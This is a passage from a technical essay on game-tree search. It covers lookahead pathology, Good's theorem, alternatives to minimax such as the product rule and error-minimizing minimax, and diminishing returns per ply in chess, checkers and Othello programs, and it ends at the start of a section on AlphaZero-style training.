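White's moves still improved with depth, so the endgame isn't a counterexample to the claim that deeper search improves decisions. But it does show how much the benefit depends on the quality of the evaluation function. Even after subtracting the bias, Sadikov and colleagues found that the noisiest functions improved for a few plies and then got worse. With noise above three moves, White could not force checkmate within the fifty moves allowed at any depth they tried. Even with less noise, the gains eventually stopped, so similar neighbours and early endings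 did not make every further ply useful.

### Path-finding on game maps

Among practical tasks, pathology is most widespread in one that has no opponent. Luštrek and Bulitko, in *Thinking Too Much*, studied how a computer-controlled character finds its way around obstacles. They took five maps from a commercial role-playing game and generated 1,000 problems, each with a shortest route of 90 to 100 steps.

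Their program examines every square up to d moves away. For the squares at the edge of this area, it estimates the remaining distance as if there were no obstacles. It then walks to the most promising edge square and searches again. Whenever a search shows that its estimate for the starting square was too low, the program raises that estimate, which eventually gets it out of dead ends.

Luštrek and Bulitko increased the search depth d from 1 to 10 and counted how often one more step of lookahead made the route longer. This happened at least once in 92.8% of the problems. One increase in nine comparisons is a lenient criterion, though, and most problems had only two or three increases. Luštrek concludes that pathology in path-finding is common but not very strong.

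When the program chose a single move from a given square, without any learning, looking further ahead turned a correct choice into a wrong one on only 3.9% of squares. Even when results were averaged over 485 random squares per problem, to match a typical journey, deeper search made decisions worse in only 16.9% of problems. Most of the harm from deeper search therefore had to come from how the program used its searches, rather than from the maps.

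One cause was learning. A program that looks only a short way ahead returns to the same squares more often, so it benefits more from the estimates it has corrected, which partly makes up for its shallow search. When Luštrek and Bulitko measured wrong moves using the original estimates, the share of pathological problems fell from 93.7% to 70.4%.

The other cause was how often the program searched. After looking ten moves ahead, it made all ten moves before searching again, whereas a program looking one move ahead searched after every move. When the program searched after every move at all depths, the share of problems with pathological route lengths fell from 92.8% to 39.8%, and routes were 1.5 to 2.6 times shorter at all depths above one. However, this required examining nearly eleven times as many squares per move at depth 10.

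Optimistic estimates were also a problem. Estimated distances that ignore obstacles are never too long, and a deeper search has more of them to choose from, so it is more likely to find one that is far too short. Luštrek and Bulitko tried pessimistic estimates, which were too long by the same amount. Pathology became somewhat less common, at 86.2% of problems, but severe cases became more frequent. Piltaver and colleagues found a clearer advantage for pessimistic estimates in the 8-puzzle.

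### When another ply should help

Searching one ply deeper should improve decisions if the evaluation function's mistakes about the winner become rarer with depth faster than backing up the values multiplies them. Forced moves, early endings and similarity between neighbouring positions all slow this multiplication. Mistakes become rarer if deeper positions are more clearly won or lost, and if the evaluation function is fine-grained enough to reflect this and doesn't itself become less accurate with depth.

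These conditions can partly substitute for one another. In Kaluža and colleagues' trees without local similarity, an evaluation function with 20 possible values is fine enough for deeper search to help when each position has four moves, but not when it has five. A game with more moves per position needs finer scores, greater similarity between nearby positions or more early endings. Chess has a high branching factor, but its nearby positions are fairly similar, it has a fair number of early endings, and its programs score positions in small fractions of a pawn.

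The case for expecting deeper search to help is weakest in games with many moves, a coarse evaluation function and results that change abruptly from one move to the next. It is also weak when searching deeper means giving something else up, as when the path-finding program reconsidered its route less often.

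## Is the fault in looking ahead or in how the results are combined?

Lookahead pathology is puzzling because free information never lowers the expected value of a decision when the reasoner uses it properly, as I. J. Good proved in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. If Good's theorem applies to game search, lookahead pathology must come from how programs use their estimates, and a better backing-up rule should reduce it.

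### Why free information can't hurt an ideal reasoner

Suppose a player gives move A a 60% chance of winning and move B a 50% chance. Choosing now, the player would pick A. But the player can first analyze B without penalty, and the analysis is equally likely to raise B's chance to 70% or lower it to 30%. If B's chance rises, the player picks B and wins 70% of the time. If it falls, the player picks A and wins 60% of the time, so the average is 65%. If the analysis could only move B's chance to 55% or 45%, the player would pick A either way and still win 60% of the time.

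The general proof follows the same steps. Let e stand for a possible result of the analysis, P(e) for its probability, and V(a, e) for the expected value of act a once the player knows e. Then

Σ P(e) × max V(a, e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × V(a, e),

where each sum runs over the results and each maximum over the acts. On the left, the player picks the best act for each result. On the right, the player must pick one act for all of them. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, summarises the step this way: the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. The guarantee concerns averages, judged by the player's own probabilities, and a single piece of news can still mislead.

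The theorem has several conditions. Getting the information must take no money, time or other resources. It must also not change what the acts are worth, the way reading a plot summary spoils a crime novel (one of Schwarz's counterexamples). After learning a result, the player must adopt the probabilities they had already assigned conditional on that result, and then choose the act with the highest expected value. Finally, the possible results must be mutually exclusive, so that the player learns exactly which one is true.

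Ahmed and Salow (2017), in *Don't Look Now*, argue that these conditions are stronger assumptions than they seem. In their example, an unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. A quick glance narrows the direction to the true one and its two neighbours. If the true direction is odd-numbered, two of the three remaining candidates are even, so the glance makes "even" look twice as likely as "odd", and vice versa. Someone who can pay 60 cents for a bet on either that returns $1 if it wins will therefore buy the losing bet after looking, and does better not to look. The possible results of the glance overlap, because different directions leave some of the same candidates open. Ahmed and Salow also describe people who may reasonably turn down free information because they dislike risk more than expected-value theory allows.

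Neither misread scores nor risk aversion explains lookahead pathology. A program reads its scores exactly, and one that simply maximises its chance of winning has no separate penalty for risk. Experiments on pathology also don't penalise the deeper search for its extra computing time, so the information counts as free.

The theorem applies to search only if we treat the true values of positions as unknown and the scores as evidence about them. The rules of a game already settle who wins from each position, so a reasoner with unlimited thinking power would learn nothing from searching. Even then, the theorem compares a decision made with extra information to one made without it, whereas a deeper minimax search replaces one set of scores with another. It evaluates the positions at the bottom of the tree and ignores the scores of nearer positions, which a shallower search would have used.

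### How much the combination loses

Beal's model is simple enough that we can calculate how much each mistake worsens the program's decisions. The table uses the version with two moves per position and a 10% error rate, in a position where one move wins and the other loses. It gives the probability that the program chooses the winning move with different scores and different ways of combining them. The ideal method calculates how likely each pattern of scores is after a winning move and after a losing one, then picks the move that is more likely to win.

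| Scores used | How the program combines them | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| One ply ahead | Picks the higher score | 90.0% |
| Two plies ahead | Minimax | 86.9% |
| Two plies ahead | Ideal method | 88.9% |
| Both | Ideal method | 97.2% |

Minimax does worse than the ideal method does with the same four scores because it ignores part of the evidence. It rates a move as lost whether one or both of the opponent's two replies look bad for the player, although two bad replies are stronger evidence against the move.

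Even the ideal method can't choose correctly 90% of the time from the distant scores alone, because in this model they are slightly poorer evidence than the two nearby scores. Using both sets of scores cuts the share of wrong choices from 10% to under 3%. Good's theorem guarantees only that the combined evidence is at least as good as the nearby scores alone. The pathology therefore arises both because minimax combines the distant scores badly and because the program discards the nearby ones.

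The size of the gain depends on whether the errors are independent. Wilson, Parker and Nau point out in *Error Minimizing Minimax* (2009) that a natural evaluation function that misjudges a position is likely to also misjudge the positions that follow it. In that case, the second set of scores adds less.

### Multiplying probabilities instead

Pearl objected to minimax on statistical grounds. A player wants to know the lowest true value the opponent can reach, but minimax returns the lowest estimate. Kaindl, Horacek and Scheucher report in *Product Propagation* (2017) that he compared this to a deadly sin among statisticians. Minimax takes the minimum of several uncertain numbers as if they were exact, when it should estimate what the minimum of the true values is likely to be.

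Pearl suggested the product rule as an alternative, and Nau tested a version of it in 1983. The rule treats each score as the probability that the player can force a win from that position. On the opponent's turn, the player wins only if every reply leaves a winning position, so the rule multiplies the win probabilities. On the player's turn, the player loses only if every move loses, so the rule multiplies the loss probabilities and subtracts the result from one.

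Suppose move A allows two replies, each leading to a position with a win probability of 0.6. Move B also allows two, which lead to 0.55 and 0.95. Minimax takes the lower number for each move and picks A, by 0.6 to 0.55. The product rule gives A 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and B 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52. It picks B because the opponent has two fair chances of refuting A but only one real chance of refuting B. One level further up, the product rule rates the player's position at 1 − 0.64 × 0.48, or about 0.69, and minimax rates it at 0.6.

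The product rule is correct only when the outcomes are independent, so that learning that one reply loses does not change the probability that the other loses. Suppose instead that the same hidden weakness decides every outcome, and that whenever a position is won, every position with an equal or higher score is won too. Then the two positions after A are either both won or both lost, so A wins with probability 0.6, while B wins with probability 0.55. These are the minimax values, and minimax remains correct for outcomes linked in this way however many plies the program backs up. In real games, outcomes are partly linked, so positions fall between these two cases.

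Nau compared minimax with the product rule on Pearl's board-splitting game, where the outcomes are independent. With ten moves left, increasing the search depth from one ply to eight lowered the share of correct choices from 67.5% to 58.1% under minimax, but raised it from 67.0% to 74.7% under the product rule. When Nau filled the boards so that neighbouring positions resembled each other, the two rules always differed by less than 1.3%.

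The improvement led to surprisingly few extra wins. Nau had the two rules play each other on 1,600 random ten-move boards at each search depth, with each side starting once. The product rule won between 47.8% and 54.9% of the games, depending on the depth and the evaluation function. Each game has only a few decisions where one rule can do better than the other. Six-ply searchers, for example, play perfectly once seven moves are left, so the result depends on the choices with ten, nine and eight moves left, and each player makes only one or two of them. Using the measured accuracies for those choices, Nau calculated that the product rule should win 53.9% of games, and it won 54.0%.

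### The better rule depends on the evaluation function

Chi and Nau (1987), in *Comparing Minimax and Product in a Variety of Games*, looked for a way to predict whether minimax or the product rule would do better. They measured how often an evaluation function ranks a lost position above a won one when it compares two random positions at the same depth. If it never makes this mistake, minimax plays perfectly. They expected the product rule to improve relative to minimax as such mistakes became more common.

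Chi and Nau compared the product rule with minimax on a small version of kalah with three pits a side, for which a computer could work out the true values. Both rules searched two plies, and each pairing played 2,000 games. The product rule won 63.4% of the games with an evaluation function that misranked 13.5% of pairs, and 51.2% with one that misranked 7.65%. In Othello, according to a 1985 thesis they cite, minimax beat the product rule in 63.1% of games when both evaluated positions by piece count, and in 82.8% when both used a stronger evaluation function.

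In one set of board-splitting games, the product rule's results did not improve steadily as ranking mistakes became more common. But the results from real games fit the idea that a backing-up rule should be chosen to suit the errors in the evaluation function. A rule that works well with a crude evaluation function may be a poor choice for a good one.

Chess programs also kept minimax because alpha-beta pruning lets it skip more work than any pruning method can for the product rule, where nearly every score affects the product. Kaindl and colleagues found in simulations that the product rule can be better when both rules search to the same shallow depth, especially if there are very many moves to choose from. But they concluded that pruning justifies minimax in chess, where programs search deeply. A rule that makes better use of each score can therefore still lose to one that needs less computation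 and so can search deeper.

### Keeping the nearby estimate when it is better

Wilson and colleagues' error-minimizing minimax addresses the other source of the pathology. The program still backs up values by minimax, but it also tracks how likely each value is to be wrong. At every position, it compares the search result with a direct evaluation and keeps whichever has the lower estimated error.

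Suppose the evaluation function errs 10% of the time and the program looks two plies ahead. After its first possible move, both of the opponent's replies look good for the program, so the search rates the move as winning. That rating is wrong if either score is wrong, which has a probability of 19%, so the program keeps its direct evaluation of the move, which has an error of 10%. After the other move, one reply looks bad for the program and the other looks good, so the search rates the move as losing with an estimated error of 9%, and the program keeps that result. The program therefore rates its own position as winning. This is wrong only if both moves lose, which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.91, or 9.1%. Without the direct evaluation, the probability would be 0.19 × 0.91, or 17.3%.

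Wilson and colleagues tested error-minimizing minimax on 10,000 of Pearl's boards with ten moves and an evaluation function that erred at random 10% of the time. It was the only one of three methods whose choices did not get worse with depth. Minimax got worse, as expected, but so did the product rule, even though the outcomes on these boards are independent. This may be because, as in the calculation for Beal's model, even an ideal combination of the distant scores can be worse than the nearby scores it replaces. When the evaluation function instead returned whichever value filled more of the board, the product rule did slightly better than error-minimizing minimax, and both did better than minimax.

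In further tests by Zuckerman and colleagues, error-minimizing minimax made over 20% more correct choices than minimax at a depth of seven plies, on 5,000 of Pearl's boards with eleven moves and a 20% error rate. They also mixed Pearl's boards with the kind on which deeper minimax search helps. With an evaluation function based on the share of winning squares, error-minimizing minimax overtook minimax once roughly half of the squares came from independent draws, so it can be useful even when a game is not fully pathological.

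They then had the two methods play 10,000 random games of modified kalah at each search depth they tried. Error-minimizing minimax did better at every depth. This is the closest of their tests to ordinary play, but they had set the assumed error rate to 20% by trial and error. The method also can't use alpha-beta pruning, so the two methods again did different amounts of work to search to the same depth.

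Error-minimizing minimax gets only part of the benefit implied by Good's theorem, because it picks one source of evidence and drops the other. If a direct evaluation with a 10% error rate agrees with a search result that has a 9% error rate, the method puts the error rate at 9%. But if the errors were independent and a win and a loss were equally likely beforehand, the answer they agree on would be wrong only about 1% of the time.

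### Averaging can fail even when every score is right

MCTS averages its results, so a few wrong scores influence it less than they influence minimax. But UCT, a form of MCTS, relies on its visits gradually concentrating on the opponent's better replies. Nguyen and Ramanujan investigated what happens when the visits don't concentrate this way.

They designed critical win-loss games, in which every position is a win for one player or the other. In a lost position, every move loses. In a won position, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a fixed probability called the critical rate. If the critical rate is 0, every move from a won position keeps the win, and if it is 1, only one move does. The computer creates positions only when the search reaches them, so the games can be as long as the researchers want.

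In a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, a player to move in a winning position has one move that keeps the win and one that loses. The table shows the share of later positions that are winning for this player after each move.

| Plies from the start | After the winning move | After the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
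| 5 | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| 6 | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| 10 | 66.8% | 66.6% |

On the player's turn, half of the moves from each position the player is winning lead to a lost position, so the share of winning positions halves. On the opponent's turn, half of the moves from each position the player is losing lead to a won position, so the share rises. In both columns, the share settles into alternating between about one third and two thirds, and the gap between the columns halves with every ply.

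The gap halves with every ply while the number of positions doubles, so the gap always amounts to one position per ply. After 20 plies, each move leads to a subtree of 1,048,575 positions, and the winning move's subtree contains only 20 more wins than the other. A program that averages over every position it has visited therefore gets nearly equal averages for the two moves. Its choice can depend on which positions in an unfinished last ply it happened to reach before time ran out.

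Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that, in games with a critical rate of 1, UCT is pathological if its exploration constant C is at least √(N³ / (2 ln N)), where N is the number of iterations. With a constant that large, the bonus for rarely tried moves outweighs any difference in results, so UCT spreads its visits evenly and its choice approaches a random guess. For 100 iterations the threshold is about 330, which is very large given that all results lie between 0 and 1. In their experiments, though, UCT often became pathological at much lower values of C.

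The theorem holds even if the program evaluates every position perfectly. With perfect evaluations, a program that looked only one ply ahead would always choose correctly. All of the harm comes from averaging the good information about the two moves with information about later positions.

For the main experiments, Nguyen and Ramanujan used games up to 50 plies long and gave UCT imperfect scores, drawn from those Stockfish gives to won and lost chess positions. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran UCT for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 iterations. At a critical rate of 1, more iterations eventually made decisions worse, whatever the number of moves per position, exploration constant or source of the scores. At 0.9, this happened mainly when there were more moves per position and UCT explored more evenly, and at 0.5 it almost never happened.

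Minimax was also pathological in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above, even though the scores were fine-grained. UCT showed little or no pathology on Pearl's boards, the standard example of minimax pathology. Those boards were much smaller than the critical win-loss games, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, whether a game tree is pathological depends partly on the rule used to search it.

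Chess has some of the features that caused trouble for UCT. Nguyen and Ramanujan found critical rates above 0.9 in many chess positions. Many other positions have low rates, however, whereas the artificial games keep the same rate from start to finish. A chess search may therefore move between positions with high and low rates, and nobody has shown that it stays among the high-rate ones long enough for UCT to get worse. Programs such as AlphaZero also concentrate their visits on plausible moves instead of exploring evenly.

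### A rule that training can adjust

Minimax, the product rule and averaging each apply a fixed formula throughout the tree. But if a trained network represents future positions internally, its weights also determine how much those positions influence the move, so training can change that influence.

Chi and Nau's kalah experiments tested a very simple blend of near and distant estimates. The direct evaluation misranked 13.5% of pairs of positions, and a two-ply search with the product rule misranked 8%. An equal mixture of the two misranked 7.65%. The gain over searching alone is small, but the experiment used only one adjustable number, and Chi and Nau tried only four values.

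A network trained to reduce its squared error could find such a weight by itself. Suppose a nearby estimate has a typical error of 1 and a distant one has a typical error of 2, both unbiased and independent. The best weighted average gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and has a typical error of 0.89, so even the noisier distant estimate helps. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the distant estimate is zero. Gradient descent would reduce the weight to zero here, so the distant estimate would do no harm.

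The right weight also varies between positions. A distant estimate should count for more after a forced exchange of pieces than in a position with many reasonable replies. A network can in principle learn to tell such positions apart. Zuckerman and colleagues report that learning techniques can improve the error estimates their method needs, which is part of the same task.

But Good's theorem assumes that the reasoner already has the right probabilities and uses them perfectly, and gradient descent guarantees neither. A network has limited training data and a fixed number of successive steps in each forward pass. Its learned weights may work in common positions but fail in rare ones, or may rely on estimates of positions far ahead because errors in those estimates seldom mattered during training. The ideal rule for combining estimates also depends on how errors in different positions are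 related, which is harder to learn than how large they are.

Searching deeper can make minimax choose worse moves, but this is weak evidence that looking further ahead would do the same to a trained network. The network could learn to use distant positions differently from minimax, or to ignore them. Whether training rewards the network for computing those positions depends on how much they add to what it can already infer from the current position.

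## How much does each extra ply gain in different games?

In Thompson's 1982 matches between versions of Belle, each extra ply between three and eight added 246 Elo points on average, which means an expected score of about 80% against a version searching one ply less. The gain showed no sign of shrinking as search got deeper.

Some researchers extrapolated the linear trend between search depth and rating, and speculated that a program searching twelve plies would have a higher rating than the world champion. But the gain from each extra ply must eventually shrink, since a program that searches 101 plies is unlikely to win 80% of the points against one that searches 100.

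### Chess programs against themselves

Several groups repeated Thompson's experiment with their own programs. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, collected the results:

| Program | Year | Depths (plies) | Games per match | Total games | Gain per ply (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1982 | 3–8 | 20 | 100 | 246 |
| Belle | 1983 | 4–9 | 20 | 300 | 217 |
| Hitech and Lotech | 1990 | 4–9 | 16 | 1,056 | 195 and 232 |
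| Phoenix | 1996 | 3–9 | 20 | 120 | 228 |
| The Turk | 1997 | 3–9 | 80 | 480 | about 200 |

The averages agree fairly well, but a trend with depth shows up only in the individual matches, which had very few games. If a program scores 75% over 20 games, the 95% margin of error is 19 percentage points either way, so its true advantage could be anywhere from about 40 to 480 Elo points. Even with 80 games, the range is roughly 110 to 295. It would have been easy to miss a gain that halved between four and nine plies, or one that grew. Heinz estimated that detecting diminishing returns takes at least 1,000 games per match.

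He then ran such matches with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial chess programs of the time. In 2,500 of the experiment's 17,150 games, two identical eight-ply versions played each other as a check on the opening book, and White scored 51.4%. The other 14,650 games made up seven matches, from six plies against five up to twelve against eleven. These depths are nominal, because Fritz could still follow some lines further and cut others short, as it would in normal play.

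Heinz later extended every match to 3,000 games. Haworth, in *Self-Play*, gives the final results, from which the last column follows:

| Depths | Deeper version won | Drawn | Lost | Score | Elo gain | Share of decisive games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 71.5% | 159 | 81% |
| 7 v 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 72.5% | 169 | 85% |
| 8 v 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 68.8% | 137 | 81% |
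| 9 v 8 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 68.4% | 134 | 81% |
| 10 v 9 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 65.9% | 115 | 81% |
| 11 v 10 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 62.9% | 92 | 76% |
| 12 v 11 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 61.8% | 84 | 75% |

The gain from an extra ply roughly halved over the range. Wins became rarer and draws more common, while losses stayed at around 11%. Heinz had already established the decline with 95% confidence from the shorter matches, but he could not determine its shape. Haworth showed that Heinz had been too cautious, partly because he treated each draw as half a win and half a loss, which exaggerates the random variation. With that corrected, the confidence that the score falls from each match to the one two plies deeper is above 99.9%.

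The changes from one match to the next are less certain. The slight rise from the first match to the second may be chance, or the extra ply may gain value at first. Haworth also asks how far the results depend on Fritz. A self-play experiment published in 2013 also showed diminishing returns with another engine, Houdini, so they are not specific to Fritz.

### Gains per ply and gains per doubling

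The Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth* page records an objection to this way of measuring. Going from five plies to six increases depth by 20%, but going from eleven to twelve increases it by only 9%, so it would be fairer to compare six against five with twelve against ten. If the gains from successive Fritz matches can be added together, the returns don't diminish by this measure, because twelve plies would beat ten by 176 points, while six beat five by 159.

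However, each extra ply multiplies the computation needed by a similar factor, so going from ten plies to twelve multiplies it by that factor twice. Each doubling of computer speed still improves play by less than the one before.

The computation needed to search another ply also differs between programs. In Belle's kind of search, each extra ply takes about six times as much, so 246 points per ply comes to about 96 points per doubling of computation. According to Heinz, two early experiments measured the gain per doubling directly and found 109 points for the program Zugzwang and 156 for TechMate. The more recent ProDeo discards far more moves in its search, so another ply takes only about twice as long. If ProDeo gained 96 points per ply, it would gain about as much per doubling as Belle, despite gaining much less per ply.

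The same caution applies to comparisons between games, since searching an extra ply takes much less computation in checkers or Othello than in chess. Comparing whether and how soon the gain declines with depth is more informative.

### Why chess looked different from checkers and Othello

In checkers and Othello, researchers saw the decline before Heinz found it in chess. *CHINOOK* (Schaeffer, Lake and colleagues, 1996) describes the checkers program that won the world man-machine title. The team's experiments suggested that the program might already have reached the depth where further search brings diminishing returns. The evidence was weak because the matches were only 40 games long. But the programmer Martin Fierz reports in a forum post (*In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*, 2003) that he repeated the experiment with his own checkers program in much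 longer matches and got the same result, this time statistically significant.

*Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) argued that chess follows the same pattern as the other two games. An extra ply helps only when it corrects an error that matters, and deeper search leaves fewer such errors to correct. But chess programs searching up to nine plies still made so many of these errors that the shrinking benefit of each extra ply did not show in match scores. *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997) compared all three games and called the apparently linear gain in chess misleading.

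Frequent errors can make the shrinking benefit of an extra ply hard to detect, as a small calculation shows. Suppose serious errors occur at random, the player who makes fewer of them wins, and an equal number gives a draw. If the shallower program averages eight errors per game and the deeper one six, the deeper one scores 70%. If two better programs average 2 and 1.5, the deeper one scores 60%. The extra ply now removes half an error per game instead of two, a drop of three quarters, but the lead over an even score has fallen only by half, from 20 percentage points to 10. This smaller decline in the score is very hard to detect in matches of 20 or even 80 games.

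The calculation may also help explain why Fritz's losses showed no trend, a question Haworth left open. In the example, wins fall from 66% to 49% and draws rise from 9% to 22%, but losses change little, from 25% to 29%. The deeper program makes fewer errors than before, which should reduce its losses. But its opponent also makes fewer, so each error by the deeper program is less likely to be offset by one of the opponent's. Real chess errors differ in size and don't simply cancel out, so the resemblance to Fritz is only suggestive.

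In Othello, the player who makes the last move of the game has a large advantage, which players call parity. Brockington explains in *Keyano Unplugged* that a program can't find out who will have parity by searching deeply near the start of the game, so its evaluation function has to estimate this. One more ply in the opening therefore does little to show who will have parity.

### How often does another ply change the move?

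Matches of thousands of games take a lot of computing and show little about where the gains come from. Researchers also run "go deep" experiments, which take less computing. They search a fixed set of positions to increasing depths and count how often the preferred move changes.

Monty Newborn introduced the method in 1985 with Belle and 447 positions. He proposed that the rating gain from a ply is proportional to the rate of change:

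gain from ply d + 1 = gain from ply d × (change rate at d + 1) / (change rate at d).

If one extra ply changes the preferred move in 20% of positions and the next ply changes it in 18%, the second ply should bring 90% of the gain from the first. For Belle, these rates of change closely matched Thompson's match results.

Robert Hyatt and Newborn next had the program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies. From nine plies on, its preferred move still changed 15–17% of the time with each extra ply. Heinz found a steady rate of about 15% up to 16 plies with his program DarkThought. Newborn's formula implies that every ply adds the same strength when this rate is constant, but the gains in the Fritz matches fell from 134 points at nine plies to 84 at twelve.

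Small samples explain part of the conflict. With 347 positions, the margin of error on a rate of 16% is about four percentage points, which could hide a slow decline. In 2005 Steenhuisen repeated the experiment with Crafty on larger sets, including 4,500 opening positions searched to 18 plies, and found that the rate of change falls exponentially with depth. How fast it fell depended on the positions he used.

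To measure that dependence, Guid and Bratko had several programs search more than 40,000 positions from world championship matches to every depth from 2 to 12 plies. The table uses figures from Guid (2010), *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*. It compares roughly balanced positions, which the program scored between 0 and 1 pawn in White's favour, with positions where White was ahead by the equivalent of two pawns or more.

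| Program and type of position | 3 plies | 6 plies | 9 plies | 12 plies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty, balanced | 36.0% | 32.3% | 27.8% | 23.2% |
| Crafty, White far ahead | 37.4% | 26.6% | 22.4% | 17.9% |
| Rybka, balanced | 28.6% | 25.4% | 22.5% | 19.0% |
| Rybka, White far ahead | 22.4% | 16.4% | 14.5% | 12.2% |

The rate of change falls with depth in every row. It is also lower when one side is far ahead, except at the shallowest depth for Crafty. Guid's explanation is that in winning positions, the scores of better moves rise faster with depth than those of weaker moves. This widens the gap between the best move and the others, so another ply is less likely to reverse their order.

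The phase of the game matters less. Steenhuisen found that changes in the program's chosen move decline faster with depth near the end of the game, but this could be because late positions are often already decided. When Guid looked only at balanced positions, the rate of these changes had no clear relation to the move number up to move 50. After move 50 the rate was lower, at 19.3% for Crafty at twelve plies.

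The benefit of searching one ply deeper varies between positions within a single game of chess, and an average gain per ply hides this variation. People seem to respond to it. Russek et al. (2025) measured how much extra computation improves the choice of move in different positions, and found that players think longer where the benefit is larger.

### A changed move is not always a better one

Newborn's formula assumes that when a deeper search prefers a different move, the new move is an improvement. Heinz objected that a program could switch back and forth between a few good moves without getting stronger. He suggested counting only "fresh" moves, which the program had not preferred at any shallower depth.

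In Guid's data, many of the changes are returns to an earlier choice. When Crafty changed its preferred move at four plies in balanced positions, the new choice was fresh (not preferred at any shallower depth) 75% of the time. At twelve plies it was fresh only 32% of the time, and another 33% of the time Crafty returned to the move it had preferred two plies earlier. Combined with the change rates, these figures imply that a fresh move appeared in about 26% of all balanced positions at four plies and 7.5% at twelve, while the overall rate of change fell by only a third.

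Fresh moves are a better sign of progress, but a fresh move may be no better than the one it replaces if several moves are equally good. *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) describes sacrifices that look poor until quite far into the search and then become the best move, and traps, which look good until then and turn out to be bad. These discoveries matter most, since just one can decide a game, while any number of switches between equal moves achieves nothing. In trees where deeper search is pathological, a program can change its move often and still make worse decisions as it searches deeper.

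To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs a way to judge moves that is more reliable than the search being tested. Go-deep experiments don't have one, so they are better at showing that a program's choices are stabilizing than at showing how much stronger it gets.

### Three reasons why the curve flattens

The gain per ply may shrink because the program has fewer mistakes left to correct. Fierz argues that this happens in checkers. Players have to capture when they can, so pieces leave the board quickly, and programs have databases that give the exact result of every position with few pieces. He estimates that a program can make mistakes only in the first 10 to 20 moves. Deeper search also reaches the database sooner, which might cut the number of moves where a mistake is possible from 20 to 10. In the calculation above, the drop from 8 and 6 mistakes per game to 2 and 1.5 could equally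 come from having a quarter as many such moves. The score would then fall from 70% to 60% even though an extra ply improves each remaining decision as much as before.

Fierz expected that chess, where perhaps 100 moves carry a risk, would not show the same decline, but the Fritz matches had already shown it. Heinz had switched off the endgame databases, and the average game stayed at 63 to 68 moves throughout, so a shrinking number of risky moves can't be the cause of the decline in those matches. Fritz wasn't close to perfect play either. Even at twelve plies against eleven, 47% of games had a winner, and unless the opening had already decided the result, one side must have made a losing mistake in each of those games.

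A second possible explanation is that draws limit the difference in strength that the score can show. When 53% of games are drawn, the deeper program can't score more than 73.5% even if it never loses, which caps its measured lead at 177 Elo points. With 30.5% draws, the cap is almost 300.

Leaving out the draws roughly separates this effect from a real loss of advantage. The deeper version of Fritz won 81% of the decisive games both at six plies against five and at ten against nine, although its measured gain fell from 159 to 115 points. Up to that depth, the decline consists almost entirely of wins turning into draws. At greater depths the share falls to 76% and then 75%, a larger drop than chance would easily produce, so the deeper program's advantage was itself shrinking. Leaving out the draws can't fully separate the two, though. If chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe,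 two programs that make fewer mistakes should also draw more often.

The third possibility is that the evaluation function already accounts for what the search would find. If a program's evaluation already includes a penalty for a knight that is about to be trapped, searching the three plies in which the opponent traps it adds nothing. Returns then diminish at a shallower depth, although the better evaluation makes the program stronger.

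Guid compared four chess programs with public ratings of 2527 (Crafty), 2827 (Shredder), 2923 (Rybka) and 3073 (Rybka 3). The stronger the program, the less often searching one ply deeper changed its move. Guid attributes this to better evaluation functions, but the programs also search differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evaluation. He also warns that rarely changing moves doesn't prove a program is strong, since one that always played the alphabetically first legal move would never change its choice.

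Comparing Hitech and Lotech comes closer to a controlled test, because Lotech was the same program with some of its chess knowledge removed. Lotech gained 232 points per ply, while Hitech gained 195. The matches had only 16 games each, so the difference could be chance, but it is in the expected direction. Aleksander Sadikov and Ivan Bratko, whose work Guid summarises, found more direct support in chess endgames with few pieces, where they could search as deep as they liked. Diminishing returns set in earlier when the evaluation function contained more knowledge.

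These three causes have different implications for whether to add another ply. If play is already near perfect, no method can improve it much. If draws are hiding the difference, the extra ply may help more than the rating suggests, for instance against an opponent who makes more mistakes. If the evaluation already reflects the results of search, the small gain from the next ply is little evidence of how valuable looking ahead was, since the program may be getting the same benefit without searching. Researchers have measured this tradeoff between training and search directly in the board game Hex.

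## How much search can a trained evaluation replace?

A game program can get stronger by searching more during the game or by training more beforehand. In programs like AlphaZero the two are hard to separate, because the network is trained largely to reproduce the results of search.

### How training copies a search

AlphaZero-style training starts from a network with random weights and uses no human games. The program plays against itself and runs MCTS before every move. At each position in the tree, it follows the move with the highest

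Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average result so far and P is the probability the policy network gives it. As in UCT, n and N count the visits to the move and to the position above it, and c is a constant. Here, however, the bonus for rarely tried moves also grows with P, so the search spends little effort on moves the network rates as poor.

In an example from Braun's *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a network at first gives the highest probability to a move that wins a pawn, say 60%, compared with 20% for a quiet alternative. The search then finds a dangerous reply to the pawn capture. The capture's average result falls, and it receives only 90 of the search's 600 visits, while the quiet move receives 450. These shares, 15% and 75%, become the policy network's training target for the position. The value network's target is mainly the final result of the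 game.

Gradient descent moves the network's outputs towards both targets, so one forward pass comes to approximate what previously took hundreds. The next search of a similar position improves on that, because it starts with the quiet move ranked first and can use its visits to look for a better one. In Braun's run, each search used 300 to 600 visits, and the program played 3.25 million games in two and a half days. Renting the hardware for that long costs about $43.

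### Playing strength with and without search

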